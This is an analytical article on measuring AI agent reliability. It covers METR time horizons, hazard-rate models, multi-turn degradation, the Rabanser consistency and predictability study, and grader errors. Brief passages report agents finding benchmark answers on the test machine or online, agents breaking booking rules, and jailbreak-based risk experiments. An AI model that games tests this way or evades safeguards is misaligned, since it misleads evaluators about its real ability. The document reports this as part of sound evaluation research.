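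The method can fail badly, as a later study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), found when it used the method to forecast how likely responses to real user prompts marked as toxic were to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. The paper shows mathematically that this can happen whenever the test lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use. If one input in 5,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none, although a deployment of 100,000 would include about 20. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and extending it does not reveal the dangerous ones.

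The proposed remedy is to fine-tune a model to reduce the error in forecasts of its risk. The researchers tested this on a language model set up to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and on an agent moving through a simple grid with rare traps. The squared forecast error on inputs held back from training fell by a factor of 14 to 60. Worst-case risk fell about as much as, or more than, it did when they trained the models to reduce risk directly, and the models still performed their main tasks. Both settings are much simpler than a commercial assistant, and the training can correct forecasts only for the kinds of failure that its inputs trigger.

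## Reliability over long tasks

An agent working on a long task has many chances to go wrong. If every step has to succeed and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 99.9% chance per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. This is the same calculation used earlier for completing several tasks in a row without a failure, applied to the steps of one task.

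### Compounding errors and recovery

The multiplication assumes that one bad step ruins the whole task, but an agent can repair some mistakes. A coding agent may see a test fail and correct its code. Suppose each step has a chance $e$ of putting the agent off course, and an agent that is off course has a chance $r$ of getting back at each later step. After $n$ steps, the chance that it is on course is

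$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this is 94% after ten steps and settles at 91% on longer tasks. Without recovery, it would be 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000.

Recovery does not help with irreversible mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong client. If each step also has a 0.1% chance of such a mistake, the agent can complete at most 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Steps may also depend on one another. For example, an agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong.

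Engineers describe how risk changes as work goes on with the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given success so far. If $S(t)$ is the chance of getting to time $t$ without a failure, the hazard rate $h(t)$ and the survival chance determine each other:

$$h(t)=-\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)},\qquad S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

A batch of new pumps has a falling hazard if the defective ones break early, while a bearing that is wearing out has a rising one. An agent's hazard might fall if the hardest decisions come first, or rise if the growing record of earlier work interferes with its later decisions.

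### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures performance on long tasks with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. When these attempts don't produce reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

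The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The curve crosses 80% at a length of $h\times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is the 80% horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

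*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed new tasks because it considers results on its previous set, Time Horizon 1.1, unreliable above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in that set take people eight hours or more, according to METR's January 2026 release notes.

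The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

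METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of set-up mistakes, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate the missing horizons. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

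$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},\qquad \frac{T_p}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The ratio to the 50% horizon is 0.322 for the 80% horizon and 0.0145 for the 99% horizon. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore mean an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

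The model also implies a delay between when an AI system can complete a task half the time and when it can do so reliably. The 80% horizon reaches any given task length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it 6.1 doublings after. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured when Ord wrote, these delays were about one year and four years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be about six months and 22 months.

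Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, had reported that newer agents were better at adapting to their mistakes.

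Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than the model predicts, and much shorter for recent language models. Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three times. The table gives METR's estimates for four language models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. METR published the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

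| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio as Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about two hours, instead of the 8.7 hours that a constant hazard rate implies. One model's ratio is weak evidence for another's, especially on different tasks, but a company that relied on the constant-hazard figure could give an agent tasks about four times too long.

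OpenAI's data on its own research work support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be roughly 50 minutes. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply about 12 minutes. Work inside a company probably includes some impossible tasks, which greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

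### Other hazard shapes

The usual alternative to a constant hazard is the Weibull curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls over time if $\kappa$ is lower, and rises if it is higher. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data in early 2026 and found $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

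The shape matters most at high success rates. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours each time.

| Weibull shape | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

If the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is held fixed, a falling hazard rate makes the agent less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate would, because more of the failures have to come early.

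Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for some task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 98% of three-minute tasks should complete only 82% of 30-minute tasks (0.98¹⁰). If tasks of both lengths are about equally difficult for the agent, the actual difference is much smaller.

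### Why the curve cannot settle the question

A success curve can suggest a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks at each length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 7% of eight-hour tasks (0.72⁸), but it succeeds on 29%, nearly all of them easy. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, both for agents and for the human curve. People's success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies about 0.4% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but it was still above 20%.

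Ruiqi Zhao proves that if a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ fits the results across tasks, the shape within each task can be $\kappa$ or any higher number. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks.

Repeated runs contain the missing information. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty $Z$, which all runs of the task share, and the agent's chance of success is $\exp\{-Z(t/s)^k\}$, where $k$ is the shape within tasks. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this:

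$$\exp\{-2Z(t/s)^k\}=\exp\{-Z(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k\}$$

Succeeding twice on tasks of length $t$ is therefore as likely as succeeding once on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. With a constant hazard, $k$ is 1 and the factor is 2. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task is 56%, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. A factor below 2 indicates a rising hazard, and a factor above 2 indicates a falling one.

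This method gives no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's published runs. In the main analysis of Time Horizon 1.1, the 95% confidence intervals for nine of the ten leading models indicated a rising hazard. When the analysis included only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten did, so the evidence for a rising hazard depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

### The same steps in a longer task

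The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this because no task appears at two lengths. Ruiqi Zhao therefore built an artificial task in which every step can be checked. The model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies it by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another. The short version is the first half of the long version.

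Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the chain had only 24 steps, but in 72% (573 of 800) when the chain had 48. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in 96-step chains than in 48-step chains.

Most of the loss for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. In a later experiment with new chains, its score fell by 9.5 points in total. Longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points and asking for more answers lowered it by 1.3, while an extra sentence in the instructions appeared to raise it by 3.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half the loss.

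The hazard also rose within single runs. If it were constant, the chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's success rate at 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than that. When the second half was run as a new task starting from the correct intermediate value, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. A user could get a similar benefit by splitting long work into parts, provided someone checks each result before the next part begins.

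Both models are small, and the chains are arithmetic exercises without tools. But if longer software tasks also start with more material to read, the rising hazard in METR's data may partly reflect tasks that are harder from the start rather than a risk that grows as the agent works.

### How far the comparison with machines goes

METR's hazard rate refers to hours of human work, whereas a pump's refers to hours of operation. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can run unattended for 27 hours, and nobody can use it to predict how often an agent will fail in a day of operation.

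The horizon curve also compares different tasks of different lengths, whereas an engineer's survival curve follows the same items over time. METR's graders check only the final result, so an agent that breaks a program in the second hour and repairs it in the third does not count as having failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) instead follows agents within a run of up to 20 steps. It treats a "claim", an action that ends the episode, as the failure, and estimates what an engineer would call the hazard rate, which is the chance of a claim at each step among the agents that have not yet made one.

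The two kinds of measure also treat repeated work differently. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A company that wants all 1,000 solved should use the probability of failure-free operation over $n$ tasks, since the horizon gives only a rough idea of the success rate on each problem.

### Instructions that arrive over several turns

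Conversations can also become long because the user gives the instructions bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, and split them into fragments. A simulated user then revealed at most one fragment per turn. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations and repeated each instruction ten times in each format.

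The researchers scored every result from 0 to 100 and calculated two measures for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, which represents a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were split across several messages instead of given in full in one, average performance fell by 39%, aptitude fell by about 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%. When all the fragments came in a single message, performance stayed at about 95% of its level with complete instructions, so breaking the instructions into fragments explains little of the decline.

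The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied more information. This is a failure of recovery, because the models could have used the new information to correct the answer.

The measures of aptitude and unreliability partly overlap. When a task is scored only as right or wrong, any result from two to eight successes in ten attempts gives an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither number. The finding that aptitude fell only slightly therefore means that the models could still succeed occasionally, not that they succeeded nearly as often. The percentages are for models from 2025 or earlier and do not describe current ones.

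### Systematic and random errors

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether longer reasoning changes the kind of error a model makes. They divided errors into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They call the share due to variance "incoherence":

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

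When results are either right or wrong, a task with success probability $p$ has a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. Agent A from the discussion of consistency always fails the same fifth of its tasks, so its incoherence is 0. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task, which gives it a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and an incoherence of 80%.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random, which the researchers call incoherence. Harder questions do not fully explain this, because incoherence was also higher when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same question. Setting a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly.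 Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, but not all.

Incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random, so it can rise because random errors increase or because systematic errors decrease. Removing half of a model's systematic errors would make it more reliable but also more incoherent. Telling the two kinds of error apart helps developers choose a remedy, because combining several attempts reduces random errors, as the researchers confirmed, but not systematic ones.

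## Whether reliability is separate from capability

Capability is what a system can do, usually summarised by its average success rate, or accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability does not follow from capability. If it did, developers could concentrate on making models more capable and expect them to become reliable as a result. They hold that their measures of reliability are independent of accuracy, and that scores on these measures improved much less than accuracy over two years of model releases. They conclude that reliability needs its own tests and its own research.

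### How Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models

The four dimensions come from a survey of industries where failures can kill people. Flight software has to respond the same way every time (consistency), and aircraft sensors have to keep working in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail (predictability). Industrial standards base the permitted failure rate on the harm a failure would cause (safety).

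Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, consists of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, each with one short correct answer. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

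Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model had that setting. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". The researchers also changed the format of the data and tools, for example changing "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the run's record for broken rules.

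The overall score is the average of three dimension scores:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{\mathcal R_{\text{con}}+\mathcal R_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}}{3}$$

The consistency score, $\mathcal R_{\text{con}}$, is the average of the scores for outcomes, actions and resources. The predictability score, $\mathcal R_{\text{pred}}$, is 1 minus the Brier loss. The robustness score, $\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}$, is the average of the ratios for faults, changed formats and paraphrases. These three scores have equal weight, so the Brier component makes up a third of the total and each of the other six components makes up a ninth. The formula excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

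### What they found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, but they do not rule out other causes, such as task difficulty.

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency was low, and the newest models did not reliably improve it across both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of time and computation varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

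**Robustness.** Most agents did almost as well with faulty tools or changed formats as without them. Paraphrasing the task had more varied effects. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost a lot on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

**Predictability.** Calibration, or how accurately a model estimates how often it succeeds, improved clearly, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination, or how well a model can tell which tasks it will fail, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA. It got worse in some of the newest models, even though their calibration had improved.

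**Safety.** Recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website run by the same group, listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Adding the 2026 models did not change the general trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

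The trend also held after two corrections. The researchers corrected the outcome-consistency formula in the preprint. They also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites, and blocked these routes before the final tests.

### Whether the measures are independent of accuracy

Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy. For an agent with an average success rate of $a$, it must lie within these limits:

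$$(2a-1)^2\le C_{\text{out}}\le 1$$

The score is an average of squares, which can never be less than the square of the average. It reaches this lower limit if the agent has the same success rate on every task, and its upper limit if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task. The lower limit is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Improving the accuracy of an agent that is right more than half the time therefore also raises the lower limit on its consistency score.

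The lower limit also rises as accuracy falls below 50%, so an agent that succeeds on 5% of tasks scores at least 0.81. An agent that failed every task and always reported 0% confidence would score a perfect 1 for both outcome consistency and predictability. Its robustness score would be undefined, because that score is a ratio of two success rates and both would be zero. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

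Their argument holds even if reliability and capability are not completely independent, as long as an agent can become much more accurate without becoming more reliable. The GAIA results show that this is possible. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy and another with 76.2% both have an overall reliability of 0.82. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a reliability of only 0.79.

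Across both benchmarks, however, the overall score follows accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.92 in the tracker's combined table. Accuracy's correlation with predictability is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The sample is small, at fifteen models from three companies, and related models may behave alike. Still, with such a high correlation, the overall score can add little information beyond accuracy.

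The reason is the Brier score. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. Each success costs it 0.01 and each failure 0.81, so its predictability score is

$$1-0.01a-0.81(1-a)=0.19+0.8a$$

This agent cannot predict which tasks it will fail, but its score rises linearly with its accuracy. The table compares its scores with those of three real models on τ-bench. The published figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

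| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Consistency, all parts | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability if always 90% confident | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. The increase would have been almost the same if GPT-5.5 had reported 90% confidence every time. GPT-5.5 has some ability to identify its failures, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, but this has little effect on its Brier score. Discrimination is therefore a better measure than the overall score of whether an agent's warnings have improved.

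### Whether reliability improved less

The finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy depends on how reliability is defined. The τ-bench figures in the table match three runs of each task, not the five described in the paper. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. If so, the consistency scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on some runs and failed on others in seven tasks, compared with six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. By this measure, reliability improved little in two years.

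The same figures imply that Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in every run on one to three of the 26 tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 18 or 19. An airline that wants an agent to handle a request correctly every time would consider that a large improvement in reliability. Outcome consistency shows little of this improvement because it scores a task that a model always fails as highly as one that it always completes.

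Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, they explain that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of its failures. They designed the reliability measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. These measures can therefore show that agents' failures are as erratic as before, but not that customers encounter as many of them.

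The two rates of progress are also hard to compare because accuracy and reliability have different scales. In the tracker's combined results, the least accurate agent scores 16.7% for accuracy and 0.69 for reliability, while the highest scores are 80.0% and 0.87. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by 18. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, accuracy gains 76% and reliability 58%, so reliability still improves less, but by a much smaller margin.

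In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years if the recent trend in reliability continued in a straight line. They consider this unrealistic because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If progress does become harder near the top of a scale, a small gain from a high starting point may represent as much progress as a larger gain from a low one.

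The researchers fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, so they did not choose the measures to produce the finding. However, the weight given to each measure still affects it. If GPT-5.5 got the same result every time it repeated a GAIA task, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.60 to 1, but its overall score would rise by only 0.04. On τ-bench, including safety would increase the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 from 0.18 to 0.24, because Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 6%.

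A public review on the preprint-review platform PREreview recommended accepting the paper but criticised the equal weights, because a bank and a research assistant need different ones and the researchers offer no method for choosing them. It also raised the possibility that correlated measures might count the same property twice. This appears to be a minor problem between dimensions, since the correlations between the three dimension scores in the combined table are only about 0.2 to 0.4. The dependence on accuracy has a much larger effect.

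**Faults.** Robustness had little room to improve because most agents scored close to 1 from the start. For tool faults, this may say more about the test than about the agents. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that end in a visible error is

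$$0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3=2.1\%$$

An agent that makes ten calls has only a 19% chance of encountering an error. The conclusion that models handle technical failures well but paraphrases poorly is therefore based on a mild test of technical failures. *ReliabilityBench* tests agents at several levels of infrastructure failure, but it is not a replication.

Differences in settings also weaken comparisons of consistency across model generations. The older models mostly ran at temperature zero, but six of the 15 models are reasoning models that ran at their providers' default settings, which may allow more random variation. Any resulting loss of consistency would come from the settings, not from the models' greater capability.

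The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one set of agent software, and a different set can change the results substantially. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows this for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published papers. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 33.3% of the tasks with the general-purpose agent that the researchers used for GAIA and 42.2% with a specialised one. With Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, it completed 77.8%, according to Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that correcting some grading errors made Claude Code's advantage even clearer, and that the group now considers the benchmark solved.

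Those figures are for accuracy, so they do not show that better software would also make GAIA runs more consistent. But some of the instability that Rabanser and colleagues attribute to models may come from outdated software. They plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The PREreview critique also questions the use of self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the question, and the use of a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues reply that asking the agent is the only practical way for customers of commercial models to measure confidence, but customers can also compare several answers to the same question, at least where repeated runs are safe. The objection to the AI judge affects only the safety scores, which are not part of the headline trend.

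Several of these problems apply less to the outcome consistency results. That measure does not depend on confidence ratings or on how the researchers weighted the dimensions. GPT-5.5's low score on GAIA also cannot be a by-product of its accuracy, because a model with 62.8% accuracy could have scored anywhere from 0.07 to 1. The model gave mixed results on many of the questions, which a user who knew only its accuracy would not have expected.

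### Whether a sufficiently capable model is reliable anyway

Reliability might not need separate work once models are capable enough, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfectly accurate agents, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability. Agents A and B from the discussion of consistency are equally accurate, but only Agent A has a fixed group of failures that developers can find and repair.

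How close a model must be to perfect accuracy depends on how serious a failure would be. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its other qualities stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. The estimate is a judgement rather than a result. An agent that suggests variable names, for example, could be useful at 90% accuracy because a programmer sees each suggestion before using it.

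On easy tasks, the best models are now accurate enough for the objection to have some force. GPT-6.2 Astra was right in 97.8% of its attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*. With that accuracy, outcome consistency cannot be lower than 0.91, so measuring it adds little. Nearly all the model's failures were on prompts that it missed every time, and fixing those means teaching it to do what it currently cannot, so the same work improves both its capability and its reliability.

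Predictability remains a separate problem even at this level. A model that succeeded in 97.8% of attempts and always stated 97.8% confidence would have a near-perfect Brier-based score of 0.98. It would still fail 22 of every 1,000 requests, and users could not tell which ones from its stated confidence. High accuracy alone can therefore produce a high score, even when the stated confidence gives users no useful warning. High accuracy also does not limit how much harm those failures do.

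Current models are far from perfect accuracy on longer professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 public tasks from 55 areas of work, and the top model on its leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them. At that level of accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from almost 0 to 1, so the pass rate is almost no help in predicting whether an agent would pass the same tasks again.

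Rabanser and colleagues expect this situation to last because researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. But a company's work does not become harder when a new benchmark appears. A firm that uses an agent to sort invoices may find it accurate enough, even while the same model fails half of a new set of engineering problems. Whether reliability needs separate attention therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

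Measuring reliability separately is easier to justify than working on it separately. A tester who repeats tasks, records confidence and rates the harm of failures will find differences between agents that accuracy scores don't show. But a reliability score that has risen slowly may still rise with ordinary improvements in training. In the experiment by Milletarì and Kundu, training that rewarded successful work raised both average success and pass^k, without a separate effort to make the model consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers worked deliberately on calibration and safety, which improved the most, but cannot confirm this because developers disclose too little about their training. Some improvements in reliability lower accuracy, as the abstention safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 did, so work aimed only at accuracy is unlikely to produce them.

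## Errors in grading

Every measure of reliability discussed so far depends on a grader's verdict on whether a run succeeded. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, but a measurement can be reliable in this sense and still be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. One problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight $P$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$, and the answer key has $\sqrt6P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but PHYBench's grading program did not recognise this and gave the answer no credit, as it would on every repeat.

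Perceived reliability is the user's own judgement of how far to trust a system's output. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* measures it with ten questionnaire items on accuracy, sources, logic, honest presentation and response to correction. In the first trial, 193 people without professional AI experience wrote prompts meant to provoke false statements and rated the responses on a scale from −1 to +1. They rated factual accuracy 0.34, traceable sources 0.18 and honest presentation 0.09. Answers were consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.87 out of 1). But nobody checked whether the responses were true, so the trial does not show that systems with high ratings make fewer mistakes. Citations, for example, may raise perceived reliability more than actual reliability, because a system can display a source more easily than a user can check it.

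### From true failures to recorded failures

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a run that failed, and a false rejection fails a run that succeeded. Let $q$ be the true failure rate, $a$ the share of failures that the grader accepts, and $b$ the share of successes that it rejects. The recorded failure rate is

$$q_{\text{obs}}=q(1-a)+(1-q)\,b$$

Suppose a system fails in 1% of runs, and its grader misses 10% of the failures and rejects 3% of the successes. The grader catches failures in 0.9% of runs (1% × 90%) and wrongly rejects another 2.97% (99% × 3%). The measured failure rate is therefore about 3.9%, almost four times the true rate.

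A tester who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for $q$:

$$q=\frac{q_{\text{obs}}-b}{1-a-b}=\frac{3.87\%-3\%}{0.87}=1\%$$

The same grader does little damage when failures are common. The table keeps its error rates fixed and varies the system.

| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.1% | 7% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |
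| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |

As a system improves, the grader has fewer real failures to catch and more successes that it could wrongly mark as failures. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of successes, even a perfect system would have a recorded failure rate of 3%. Halving the true failure rate from 2% to 1% would lower the recorded rate only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-rejection rate when failures are rare. If the grader rejects 3% of successes but the tester assumes 3.5%, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 0.4% instead of 1%. If the tester assumes 2.5%, the estimate is 1.6%, and at 4% it is negative. Experts would have to check about 4,500 correct answers to estimate a false-rejection rate of 3% to within half a percentage point.

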